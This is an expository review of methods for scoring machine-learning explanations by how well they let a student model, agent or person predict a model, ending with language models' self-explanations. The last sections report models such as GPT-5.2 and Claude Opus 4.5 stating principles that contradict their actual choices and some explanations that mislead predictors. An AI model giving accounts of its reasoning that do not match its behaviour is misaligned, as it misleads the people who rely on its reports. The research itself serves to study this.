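The score would be of little use if the ranking of explainers changed with every student. Pruthi's team measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of explainers that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.52 across all 21 pairings of their seven set-ups, which means that two set-ups put about three in four pairs of explainers in the same order, on average. When only the learning method differed, tau averaged 0.64.

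An individual explainer's rank can still change a lot between models. DeepLIFT ranked close to last among the explanations for BERT-base with multitask learning, where it scored lower than using no explanation, but it ranked second, behind attention, for the larger BERT trained the same way.

The team also varied the size, learning rate and batch size of the BiLSTM with attention, and reported an average tau of 0.95 across five configurations, but recomputing tau from the ranks printed in the paper gives roughly 0.7. Attention ranks first or second in every configuration, so the main result still holds.

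The comparison with sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the two scores that delete words, gives an average tau of 0.39. LIME ranks first on both, with a sufficiency of 0.06 and a comprehensiveness of 0.32, compared with 0.11 and 0.28 for attention. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to LIME running the model on texts with words missing, as the two scores do.

The average of 0.39 covers values from −0.06 to 0.76, depending on the student. Each ranking also includes the random words and the trivial code, which usually rank low and so make it easier for the rankings to agree. For BERT-base with attention regularisation, leaving them out reduces the agreement with comprehensiveness from 0.54 to 0.29.

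LIME may have taught students poorly partly because of its settings, since the team gave it only twice as many damaged texts as the review had words. But LIME's highlights ranked first on both removal scores, which would be very unlikely if they were mostly noise. It seems more likely that the words whose removal changes the output are often not the words that best teach a student.

### Thirty people in place of the student

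Pruthi and colleagues then tried their test on 30 crowdworkers in three groups. Each worker studied 40 film reviews that were shown with the teacher's outputs and had some words highlighted, then guessed the teacher's outputs on 20 new reviews without highlights. The highlights came from LIME, attention, or random selection. Half the reviews were ones the teacher had got wrong, so that workers couldn't succeed just by judging the reviews well.

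Workers averaged 68% with LIME, 69% with attention and 75% with random words. None of the differences was statistically significant (p = 0.35 for random against LIME, 0.14 for random against attention, 0.87 for LIME against attention).

The test with people was too small to show that random highlights are better or that attention doesn't help. A worker whose true accuracy is 70% will often score 10 points higher or lower on a test of 20 reviews. With ten workers in each group, the difference between two groups has a standard deviation of about 4.6 points from chance alone, so a difference would have to reach about 9 points to be significant. For the BERT-base student with 1,000 reviews, attention's lead over random words was 3.3 points, which would be too small for this test to detect in people.

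The study does provide evidence against a large benefit. If attention highlights really beat random ones by ten points for people with 40 examples, a result that put them six points behind would be very unlikely. The study can't show whether highlights of any kind help, because every worker had some.

Forty reviews is also far fewer than the thousand or more in the main comparison. An earlier human study by Hase and Bansal, with 16 or 32 examples, likewise found no significant differences between explainers. Chen and colleagues point out that the automatic test was not designed to copy the conditions of a human study, and they see the mismatch in results as confirmation of this. Pruthi's team suspects that people struggle to learn a model's behavior from a few fixed examples, and suggests letting them query it with their own inputs.

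### What else could produce a high score

An explanation that listed all the teacher's weights would allow a perfect imitation, but no person could use it. Pruthi and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They restrict explanations to forms that people can read, such as highlighted words, and use students whose architecture differs from the teacher's, so that the weights can't be copied. Under this restriction, the test can compare two sets of highlights of equal length, but nobody has settled how to compare highlights with a written sentence, which may carry much more information.

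Attention ranks first when the student learns by adjusting its own attention, which also looks suspicious. A mostly convincing reply is that attention does well under multitask learning too, even when the student is a BiLSTM with no attention layer. For that student, attention came third with 4,000 reviews, behind layer conductance and integrated gradients, and first with 8,000.

A broader version of the objection still applies, because some explanations may be easier for a neural network to absorb. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, trained students to reproduce a teacher model's translations and multiplied the students' internal attention scores by the teacher's attributions. For German to English, the students' BLEU score, which measures overlap with the teacher's wording on a scale of 0 to 100,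 rose from 54.6 to 75.4 with attributions from attention and to 67.3 with those from integrated gradients.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues then trained a separate network to reconstruct the attributions. Attention was the easiest to reconstruct, and the explainers whose most important words the network recovered best also helped students most. Attention may therefore score well because its patterns are easy for this kind of network to produce, whether or not they are the most faithful. The experiment is not a clean test of Pruthi's version, though, because the students kept the attributions at test time. Those attributions were computed from the finished translation, so they could reveal information about it.

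Dependence on the student is harder to remove. Pruthi's team recommends averaging over varied students and, where possible, checking the results with the intended users. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) shows why one student isn't enough. It trained language models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to five simulators of different strengths. The trained models' explanations helped the weak simulators and hurt the strong ones, apparently because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

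### Explanations trained to teach

Once there is a score for teaching, an explainer can train on it. Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, do this with a method they call SMaT, which leaves the teacher unchanged and repeats three steps:

1. The student takes a training step towards matching the teacher's outputs and explanations.
2. The method measures how well the student predicts the teacher on other inputs, without explanations.
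3. The explainer changes in whatever direction would have reduced the student's error.

The explainer here is a weighted mixture of the teacher's attention heads. A network like BERT runs many attention computations in parallel, each called a head. SMaT learns a weight for each head, and many of the weights end up at zero. The table shows the median simulation accuracy of five students on film reviews.

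| Explanations | 500 reviews | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 83.4 | 84.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 83.0 | 81.8 | 84.2 |
| Attention, average of all heads | 83.0 | 85.7 | 90.1 |
| Attention, last layer only | 80.9 | 83.2 | 91.5 |
| Attention, learned by SMaT | 91.5 | 92.6 | 92.8 |

A student trained on 500 reviews with learned explanations imitated the model better than one trained on 2,000 reviews without explanations. The gains were much smaller for images, where accuracy rose from 84.0 to 85.4 with 4,500 training pictures.

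Integrated gradients was second best for Pruthi's BERT-base students, but here, with 1,000 reviews, students did worse with it than with no explanations. Fernandes and colleagues suggest this happened because they passed on a weight for every word instead of keeping only the top 10%. If so, the ranking depends on how the experimenter prepares the explanation as well as on who receives it.

The learned explanations also agreed better with words that people had highlighted, and three volunteers ranked them first for images. But the volunteers were judging plausibility, meaning how closely each explanation matched the way they would explain a similar decision. Nobody tested whether the explanations helped people predict the model. Fernandes and colleagues themselves warn against judging explanations by simulation accuracy alone.

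### Learning about the teacher or about the task

A student can come to agree with an accurate teacher just by getting better at the task. The human highlights in the first experiment contained no information about any model's inner workings, yet BERT learned a good deal about film reviews from them. An explainer that marked words like "dreadful" and "superb" without using the teacher at all might do well for the same reason. A gain in simulation accuracy is therefore evidence that the explanations are useful to the student, but only indirect evidence that they are faithful to the teacher.

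One way to separate the two is to swap explanations between models. Hong and Roth (2026) did this in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* with three language models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Another language model, the judge, predicted each model's answer to a follow-up question. When the judge predicted the answers of Llama, one of the three, seeing Llama's step-by-step reasoning for the first question raised the judge's exact matches by 24.0 percentage points. The same reasoning added 18.2 points on average when the judge predicted the other two models, so about three quarters of the benefit carried over to them.

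Hong and Roth also ran a version of Pruthi's test with a smaller language model as the student. Only step-by-step reasoning consistently helped the student. Quoting the sentence that an attribution method ranked highest had raised the judge's exact matches by 10 to 17 points, but the trained student did not show the same gain. This may be because the prompts printed in the paper do not include the passage for the judge, so a quoted sentence could supply missing text, whereas the student already had the passage.

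## Chen et al. 2022: training a simulated user on the task

Pruthi's students all predict the teacher's output. People who use explanations often want to know something else, such as whether a higher income would get a loan approved or whether the training data contained an error. Chen and colleagues train a second model, the *agent*, to answer the user's question from the same information a participant in a human study would see. They call the method SimEvals, for simulated evaluations, and the score is the agent's accuracy on new questions.

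SimEvals are meant to make human studies more efficient. Most of these studies can test only a few explainers, and researchers tend to pick popular ones. Chen and colleagues propose running SimEvals on many candidates and testing only the promising ones on people.

### The three steps

The experimenter first chooses a dataset, a type of model to explain, and a rule that gives the correct answer to each question. The procedure then runs once for each explainer:

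1. Generate the questions. Each one contains everything a participant would see, such as an input, its explanation and sometimes the model's output, together with the correct answer.
2. Train the agent on some of the questions. This corresponds to the practice round of a human study, in which participants learn from feedback.
3. Test the agent on the rest.

A separate baseline agent gets the questions without explanations. The agents learn from examples, so the experimenter doesn't need to know in advance how to use an explanation. ExpO's simulated user, by contrast, followed a fixed rule.

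Unlike Pruthi's students, the agent in SimEvals still has the explanations at test time. This is reasonable for most questions, since a loan applicant who can read the answer directly from an explanation has what they wanted. It is a problem only when the question is what the model will output, as in one of Chen's three tasks.

### Does the output rise if this feature rises?

The clearest of the three tasks comes from a criticism of SHAP by Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They consider the model $2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The average score is 0 and someone with $x=1$ scores 2, so SHAP credits $x$ with +2. That person might conclude that a higher $x$ would give a higher score, but 2 is already the maximum.

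Chen and colleagues built a task around this problem and presented it to people as furniture pricing. Each question gives an item's height $h$, length $l$ and predicted price, and asks whether the price would rise if the item were longer. The true price is

$$30\pm\bigl[(h-h^*)^2-(l-l^*)^2\bigr],$$

where a coin flip decides the sign, and $h^*$ and $l^*$ are random numbers between 10 and 15. With the plus sign, the price rises with length until $l^*$ and then falls. With the minus sign, it falls and then rises. Every question has its own formula and its own model, trained on 5,000 made-up items, so the agent can't succeed by memorising where one model rises and falls.

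For example, an item might have length 11.5, and two models with the plus sign might have their peaks at 12.5 and 10.5. If the item were longer, the first model would predict a higher price and the second a lower one. LIME's weight for length approximates the slope near the item, so its sign should give the answer, positive for the first model and negative for the second.

SHAP compares the item with the average item. In both models, the item's length is one unit from the peak, and the training lengths are spread evenly over the five units on either side of the peak, so their average squared distance from it is 25/3. The SHAP value for length is therefore 25/3 − 1 = 7.33 in both models. An agent would see the same measurements, price and SHAP values in two questions with opposite answers.

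SHAP still helps a little, because $l^*$ always lies between 10 and 15. If the SHAP value implies that an item of length 11.5 is two units from the turning point, the turning point must be at 13.5, since 9.5 is out of range. The lengths in the questions run from 11.25 to 13.75, so this reasoning answers only about a quarter of the questions, and the rest must be guessed. Even a user who made perfect use of exact SHAP values would get only about 62.5% of the answers right.

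The agents did almost exactly what this calculation predicts. In the table, GAM stands for generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per feature. Its explanation gives the height of each curve but, like SHAP's, not the slope.

| Explanation | Agent, 4 training questions | 16 | 100 | 1,000 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 92.9% | 94.5% | 99.2% | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 56.3% | 52.5% | 57.3% | 64.9% | 41.4% |
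| GAM | 56.0% | 53.5% | 57.3% | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| None | 52.1% | 55.6% | 57.9% | 60.3% | 48.6% |

LIME's lead after four questions depends on the agent, which was a neural network. With LIME, an agent made of decision trees still did no better than guessing after 16 questions, but reached 99.6% after 64.

The human participants were 80 Mechanical Turk workers, 20 for each row. Each answered 15 practice questions, with feedback after every five, and then 15 test questions without feedback. The LIME group did significantly better than each of the other three groups (p < 0.01), which did not differ significantly from one another. Scores in the LIME group also varied about twice as much as in the others, probably because only some workers discovered how to use the numbers.

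Participants were told very little about what the numbers meant. In a pilot study with fuller instructions, several participants treated the definition as a strategy and stopped learning from the feedback. A company that gave LIME explanations to its customers could tell them to look at the sign, so 69.4% may understate how useful LIME could be here.

SHAP's failure extends beyond furniture. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods whose attributions add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output, and which treat each term of an additive model separately. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any such method, any attribution value is compatible with any behaviour near the input, because a flexible enough model can compensate further from the input. Someone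 who sees only the attribution therefore has no guarantee of doing better than guessing at random whether to raise or lower a feature.

In Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments with neural networks and real data, SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did better than guessing on tabular data, but not on images. LIME's near-perfect score therefore probably depends heavily on the smooth functions of two features that Chen et al. used. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model many times with the feature changed, and anyone who can do that has little need for an attribution to answer this question.

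### Predicting the output

In the second task, forward simulation, the agent predicts the model's output from an input and its explanation. The model predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Chen and colleagues compared their agents with the human participants in Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020).

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some came back for a second test, which made 39 tests and 2,166 answers in all. There were two kinds of test:

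- **Forward:** students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new inputs again.
- **Counterfactual:** students saw an input with the model's output and predicted the output for an edited version, first without an explanation of the original and then with one.

As in Pruthi's human study, the model was wrong on half the forward questions. The explainers were LIME; Anchors, which finds a rule that nearly always leads to the same output; a prototype method, which shows a similar known case; a decision-boundary method, which shows a few edits that would flip the output; and a combination of all four. The table gives the change in accuracy after explanations, in percentage points. The first two columns combine both kinds of test, and the last two combine film reviews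 with census records.

| | Film reviews | Census records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3* | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Combination | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two starred changes are statistically significant, and among 20 results about one would be significant by chance. The margins of error are mostly between 8 and 12 points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. No group took the tests twice without explanations, so practice could account for some of the changes.

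Students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. The combination was among the highest rated, although it didn't clearly help, and the ratings did not predict whether a student would answer correctly. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Hase and Bansal conclude that people's ratings of an explanation may be a poor measure of how much it helps them.

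Ranking the explanations of census records by the accuracy of Chen's agents gave the same order as ranking them by the accuracy of the students. With 16 training records, the agent was right 94.2% of the time with LIME, 89.2% with Anchors and 82.3% with no explanation. Students were right 81.9%, 75.8% and 70.7% of the time, respectively.

This match is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the two experiments tested different things. The students' figures combine the forward and counterfactual tests, and in the forward test students never saw explanations of the records they were asked about. The agent did see them, and its LIME explanations included LIME's own estimate of the model's output, which the agent only had to copy. The agent reached 99.3% with SHAP values, which add up to the model's output once the baseline is included. Hase and Bansal had left explanations out of the forward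 test questions for this reason, saying that including them would make the task trivial.

An agent given only LIME's weights, with no estimate of the output, still did better than one given no explanations (96.3% against 88.7% with 1,000 training records). So some of LIME's advantage remains, but a fair comparison with people would require testing them with the same information.

### Finding an error in the training data

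The third task is to determine whether a model's training data contained a particular error. In some versions of the census data, Chen and colleagues replaced the ages of some high earners with the average age, 38, as an analyst might if those ages were missing. A model trained on such data learns that being exactly 38 is a strong sign of a high income.

A single record shows little about this, so each question includes a set of records with the model's outputs and explanations. The columns show how the agent's accuracy depends on the size of the set. People saw 1,000 records at once, as scatter plots of each feature's importance against its value.

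| Explanation | Agent, 1 record per question | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 63.2% | 84.0% | 99.8% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 64.8% | 87.7% | 100% | 100% | 64.4% |
| LIME | 55.2% | 56.9% | 64.5% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Output only | 57.5% | 57.4% | 58.2% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

Here LIME does badly and SHAP does well, the reverse of the furniture task. This is probably because SHAP and GAM measure how much each person's age adds to the output, so a plot of these values has a visible spike at 38. LIME estimates the trend around each person's age, which can smooth over a spike one year wide. Each group again had 20 people, and SHAP and GAM both beat LIME, though the differences were only just significant (p = 0.041 and 0.036).

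The near-perfect scores depend on how common the error is. An earlier study by Kaur and colleagues inspired the task and described changing the ages of 10% of high earners. Chen's team found that changing 30% gave plots more like the ones in that study. At 10%, the agent's accuracy was 82% with SHAP, 75% with GAM and 62% with LIME, and the SHAP and GAM figures varied greatly between runs.

Another error was that two features carried the same information in 90% of records. The agent detected it 99.7% of the time with SHAP, 71.9% with GAM and 55.3% with LIME. A score that gives explainers one fixed ranking, whether by faithfulness or by anything else, can't be right for both this task and the furniture one.

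### How well the agents predict people

In the two tasks where Chen and colleagues ran their own human studies, every large gap between agents was also a significant gap between groups of people. Small gaps between agents did not appear in the human results. On the furniture task, the agent did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse. Chen and colleagues say that researchers should pay attention only to statistically significant differences between agents, and that an agent's accuracy does not predict how accurate people will be.

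The second warning is necessary, since agents reached 99.7% and 100% accuracy where people reached 69.4% and 67.4%. The human studies were also a fairly easy test of the method, because in both, the best explanations contained a nearly perfect answer and the worst contained very little. A researcher choosing between an explainer that takes the agent to 80% and one that takes it to 87% can't tell from these results whether people would notice a difference.

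An appendix to the paper lists reasons why agents and people may diverge. An agent with enough data can benefit from a long, complicated explanation that would overwhelm a person. In pilot studies, even three features were too many for the workers, which is why the furniture has only two measurements. The screen layout affects people but not the agent. An explanation also doesn't have to be faithful to help the agent, which could learn to read a hidden code that people would miss. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend checking faithfulness and stability separately, and their experiments use only well-known explainers that nobody designed to produce such a code.

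A low score doesn't prove that an explanation is useless to people either, because they still learn some things better than machines do and may have knowledge that the agent lacks.

### Fraud analysts

Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried SimEvals on a real job in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*. Professional analysts had reviewed online purchases for fraud in an earlier study by Amarasinghe and colleagues. For each purchase, the analysts saw 112 features, a fraud model's score and, in three of the conditions, the six features that an explainer rated most important. The measure was regret, the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions.

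Martin and colleagues trained each simulated user on 1,000 purchases and tested it on 500 that the analysts had reviewed with the same explainer. The table shows regret, with 90% intervals in brackets. TreeSHAP is a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, and TreeInterpreter is another explainer for such models.

| Explanation | Simulated user | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
| TreeInterpreter | 0.071 (0.054–0.087) | 0.100 (0.081–0.119) |
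| TreeSHAP | 0.081 (0.052–0.105) | 0.097 (0.078–0.116) |
| LIME | 0.103 (0.061–0.131) | 0.116 (0.087–0.145) |
| Score only | 0.097 (0.047–0.127) | 0.092 (0.068–0.112) |

Neither simulated users nor analysts did clearly better with any explainer than with the fraud score alone. Martin and colleagues count this as agreement between the two groups and think SimEvals could have helped the original study choose better explainers.

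They also acknowledge that the small sample limited the statistical power, which matters because two experiments that are both too small to detect a difference will usually both find none. With TreeInterpreter, the simulated user's regret was 27% lower than with the score alone. That would be a valuable improvement if real, but the test could not distinguish it from noise. Each condition also used different purchases, so some of the variation between rows is unrelated to the explanations.

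The simulated users agreed only modestly with analysts on individual purchases. When Martin and colleagues used them to predict which purchases an analyst would call fraudulent, the simulated users had an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.73, where guessing scores 0.5. The fraud model's own score predicted analysts' decisions equally well (0.70 to 0.73), so training a simulated user did not improve these predictions.

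A further experiment removed the purchase and left only the score and the explanation. Regret barely changed with TreeInterpreter (0.072) but rose to 0.152 with LIME, whose explanations repeated the same few features and used only 31 of the 112. Martin and colleagues suggest that analysts might save time by looking only at a good explanation, but they did not test this on analysts.

Language models can act as simulated users without this training. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated a user study that had compared two kinds of explanation, with seven language models as the participants. It reproduced most of the original study's conclusions, though results differed between models. *ConSim* (2025) uses language models in the same role to score explanations made of general concepts instead of words or pixels. It presents them as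 an approximation that can justify a human study, not as a replacement for one.

### What an explanation is worth to a decision

If people get 69% with an explanation, it would help to know how much better they could possibly have done, and how much they already knew. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, answer both questions with decision theory. They describe a task by the actions available, the possible states of the world, and a utility $u(a,s)$ for taking action $a$ when the state is $s$. They then imagine an ideal agent who knows all the probabilities and always picks the best action. If this agent sees information $V$, its average utility is

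$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\mid V=v\bigr]\Bigr].$$

In one of their examples, a doctor decides whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and doing nothing is worth 0.5. If 40% of patients have the disease, the best choice without further information is never to biopsy, for a utility of 0.5. Now suppose a scan divides patients into two equal groups, with a 70% risk in one and 10% in the other. The doctor can biopsy only the first group, which raises the average utility to (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6, so the scan is worth 0.1.

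Guo and colleagues write $X$ for the input, $R_\varnothing$ for the ideal agent's utility with no information about the case, and $A^H$ for the decisions people make without the explanation.

- The *theoretic value*, $R_X-R_\varnothing$, is the most that anyone could gain from using the input perfectly.
- The *human-complementary value*, $R_X-R_{A^H}$, is the part of that gain which people's own decisions don't already contain.
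- The *behavioural value* is the difference in average utility between people who get the explanation and people who don't.

The explanation doesn't appear in the first formula because an explainer computes it from the input and the model's prediction, and an ideal agent who already has those learns nothing more from it. Explanations can help real people only because people fail to extract everything from the input, or fail to act on what they know. The proof assumes one fixed model, but in Chen's furniture task every question has a different model, so LIME's weights contain information that the measurements and the price don't.

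In the second formula, $R_{A^H}$ is what the ideal agent could achieve by looking only at people's decisions, which may be better than what the people achieve themselves. For example, if someone were wrong every time, the agent could reverse every decision and always be right. If people know things that are not in $X$, Guo and colleagues add people's decisions to the input before computing the maximum.

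A researcher can compute the three values in order, starting with the theoretic value, which comes from existing data. If it is small, the researcher looks for another task. Otherwise, the researcher collects decisions from people without explanations and computes how much those decisions could still improve. Finally, the researcher runs an experiment with explanations and compares the actual gain with the possible one. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) extends the second step to any pair of decision-makers, for example to measure what people's decisions add to a model's predictions.

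Guo and colleagues applied this to an earlier study in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Unaided decisions improved the ideal agent's accuracy by only about 0.1, a fifth of the theoretic value, leaving about 0.4 to gain. Heatmaps over the words raised people's accuracy by 0.10 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.13) and similar example reviews raised it by 0.08, so the heatmaps recovered about a quarter of the remaining 0.4.

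Heatmaps that highlighted words at random raised accuracy by 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10). Much of the benefit may therefore have had little to do with which words were highlighted, and this would not have been clear from the behavioural value alone.

In a second study, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Four kinds of explanation on two datasets changed their accuracy by between −0.02 and +0.01. Nearly all of these explanations added almost no information to the decisions people had already made. Guo and colleagues say that their method would have predicted this failure. That seems right, but they made the calculation after the results were known. Making such predictions beforehand would be a stronger test.

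The theoretic value is also hard to measure. Every review is a different text, so an ideal agent fitted to the data could memorise the right answer to each one and appear perfect. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues group similar reviews and give the agent only each review's group. The estimated maximum then depends on how they form the groups.

Their specific objection to SimEvals is that it measures what an agent can predict from the information it gets, but an explanation that contains little information may still help people use what they know. For example, a plain warning that the model is often wrong gives no information about a particular patient, but it could lead a doctor to rely on her own examination. An agent without an examination to rely on would gain nothing from the warning.

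## Scoring explanations that language models write about themselves

A language model that judges whether a patient has heart disease can also write a paragraph giving its reasons. Scores based on deletion don't work on such a paragraph, because it doesn't mark any words to delete. Neighbourhood fidelity can't be calculated either, because the paragraph contains no formula that returns a number for another patient. The text may also be fluent and medically sensible but wrong about how the model reached its answer. Scoring it requires reading it and working out what it implies about the model's behaviour, which researchers often have a second language model do.

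Some earlier tests planted a misleading hint in the question and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned using it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such hints mislead newer models less and less often, which leaves these tests little to detect. The paper instead measures how well an explanation predicts what the model does next.

### Guessing the answer to a related question

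Suppose a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer yes to "Can penguins fly?" as well. If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the second answer is correct. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023, a different team from the one behind SimEvals) introduced a score called *counterfactual simulatability*, based on whether such expectations match the model's answers. A counterfactual here is a related question, such as the one about penguins.

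In their experiments, language models wrote up to ten related questions for each explanation. A reader then decided whether the explanation implied an answer to each question, and the team dropped those with no implied answer. *Precision* is the share of the remaining questions on which the implied answer matches the model's actual answer. *Generality* is one minus the average similarity between those questions. "Humans do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork" because it implies answers to a wider range of questions. Because the explanation was written for a different question, it is much less likely to leak the answer that the reader has to guess.

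GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 averaged 80% precision on yes/no questions that require several facts, where guessing would get about 50%. In one case, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because people in Muslim countries rarely eat pork, then answered that pork belly is not hard to find there. When researchers checked the score by making the models justify the answer they had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

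People's ratings of how convincing an explanation was were almost uncorrelated with its precision (0.01 to 0.02). The raters' scores correlated with one another at about 0.38, so careless rating can't explain the result. Training a model to write explanations that people like would probably not make the explanations more predictive.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues also tested whether a language model could replace the human reader. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. On the yes/no questions, kappa was 0.49 between GPT-4 and people, and 0.50 between one person and another. On a second task, choosing the better of two replies, it was 0.30 between GPT-4 and people, and 0.27 between people. GPT-4 was therefore about as good a reader as another person, but people did not agree closely with each other. For instance, after reading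 a model's comparison of monkey and human lifespans, some annotators thought they could tell how it would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?" and others did not.

A reader who knows that GPT-4 is usually right could guess many of its answers without the explanations, so a precision of 80% doesn't show that the explanations helped. The later scores compare guesses made with and without explanations.

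### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne and colleagues released Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) in February 2026. It takes four steps:

1. The model under test answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A predictor, which is another language model, sees the question, the answer and a related question. It guesses how the first model will answer the related question.
3. The predictor guesses again with the explanation added.
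4. The first model answers the related question, and the experimenter marks both guesses.

If $A_{\text{without}}$ and $A_{\text{with}}$ are the predictor's accuracies over many questions, then

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}.$$

The numerator is the gain in simulation accuracy, as in Pruthi's test, except that the predictor reads the explanation and is not trained. The denominator is the largest possible gain. An NSG of 1 means the explanations removed every error, 0 means they made no difference, and a negative value means they made predictions less accurate.

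For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. The gain is 9.55 percentage points out of a possible 27.50, so NSG is 34.7%.

Dividing by the possible gain matters when some models are easier to predict than others. Explanations from Qwen 3 4B and Claude Opus 4.5 both raised the predictors' accuracy by 7.4 points, but accuracy started at 69.3% for Qwen and 74.0% for Claude, so Claude's explanations removed a larger share of the errors (28.4%, against 24.2% for Qwen's). The division also makes the score noisy when the predictor starts out nearly perfect, because a few guesses can then change it a lot.

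The related questions come mostly from existing tables about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, bank marketing and employee turnover. Mayne and colleagues turned each row into a plain English description. Two rows count as related if they differ in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. Earlier methods inserted random words or changed one feature at a time, which could produce impossible cases, such as a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause after 40. The seventh dataset, Moral Machines, consists of generated dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of questions.

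The team tested 18 models from five families and averaged the results over five predictors. The table's last column shows the share of cases in which all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | With explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
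| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations helped predictors for all 18 models, with NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. Very small models explained themselves badly, but size stopped mattering above a low threshold. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored highest. For the Qwen models, the team also compared the explanation written for the user with the model's private chain of reasoning. The explanations were more useful to predictors, although they averaged 135 words and the reasoning averaged 722.

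### One's own explanation or another model's

Any sensible paragraph about heart disease might help a predictor, no matter who wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave soon. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed that she had been there for under two years, while Claude's stressed that her pay and position were low for her age and education. In the related question, she had a postgraduate degree and had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors guessed both answers correctly when given each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the explanations were swapped.

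| Family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations scored higher than those written by other models, and Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is statistically reliable but small. Other models' explanations provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit, so most of what NSG measures requires no self-knowledge.

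Part of the shared benefit seems to come from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect changes that don't occur. When the tested model gave the same answer to both questions, predictors without an explanation wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of cases, compared with 12% to 20% for predictors with one. Mayne and colleagues count this in the explanations' favour, which is fair if the aim is to help a reader predict. But a predictor that always repeated the first answer would avoid this mistake without reading any explanation.

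Stronger predictors also benefit less from explanations. Gemini 3 Flash was right 79.4% of the time without explanations, about as often as the best of the three weaker predictors was with them (79.5%). Explanations added 4.8 points to Gemini's accuracy, compared with 11.9 for Qwen3-32B. Normalising doesn't remove the difference, since those gains are about 23% and 34% of the errors each predictor made without explanations. NSGs are therefore comparable only when they come from the same predictors. The ranking of the 18 models varied less between predictors, with an agreement of 0.75 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. None of the five predictors was among the strongest models available, and a stronger one might benefit more from explanations or need them less.

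### Where the explanations failed

In one driving dilemma, going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that a car should not swerve into people when the numbers are equal. When the sexes were reversed, it swerved, so the men died both times. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same. Anyone who believed the stated principle would have wrongly predicted that the car would go straight again.

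Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. Between about 6% and 15% of explanations met this definition, depending on the model. The definition includes some cases where the explanation did not mislead the predictors, because they might have been wrong without it too.

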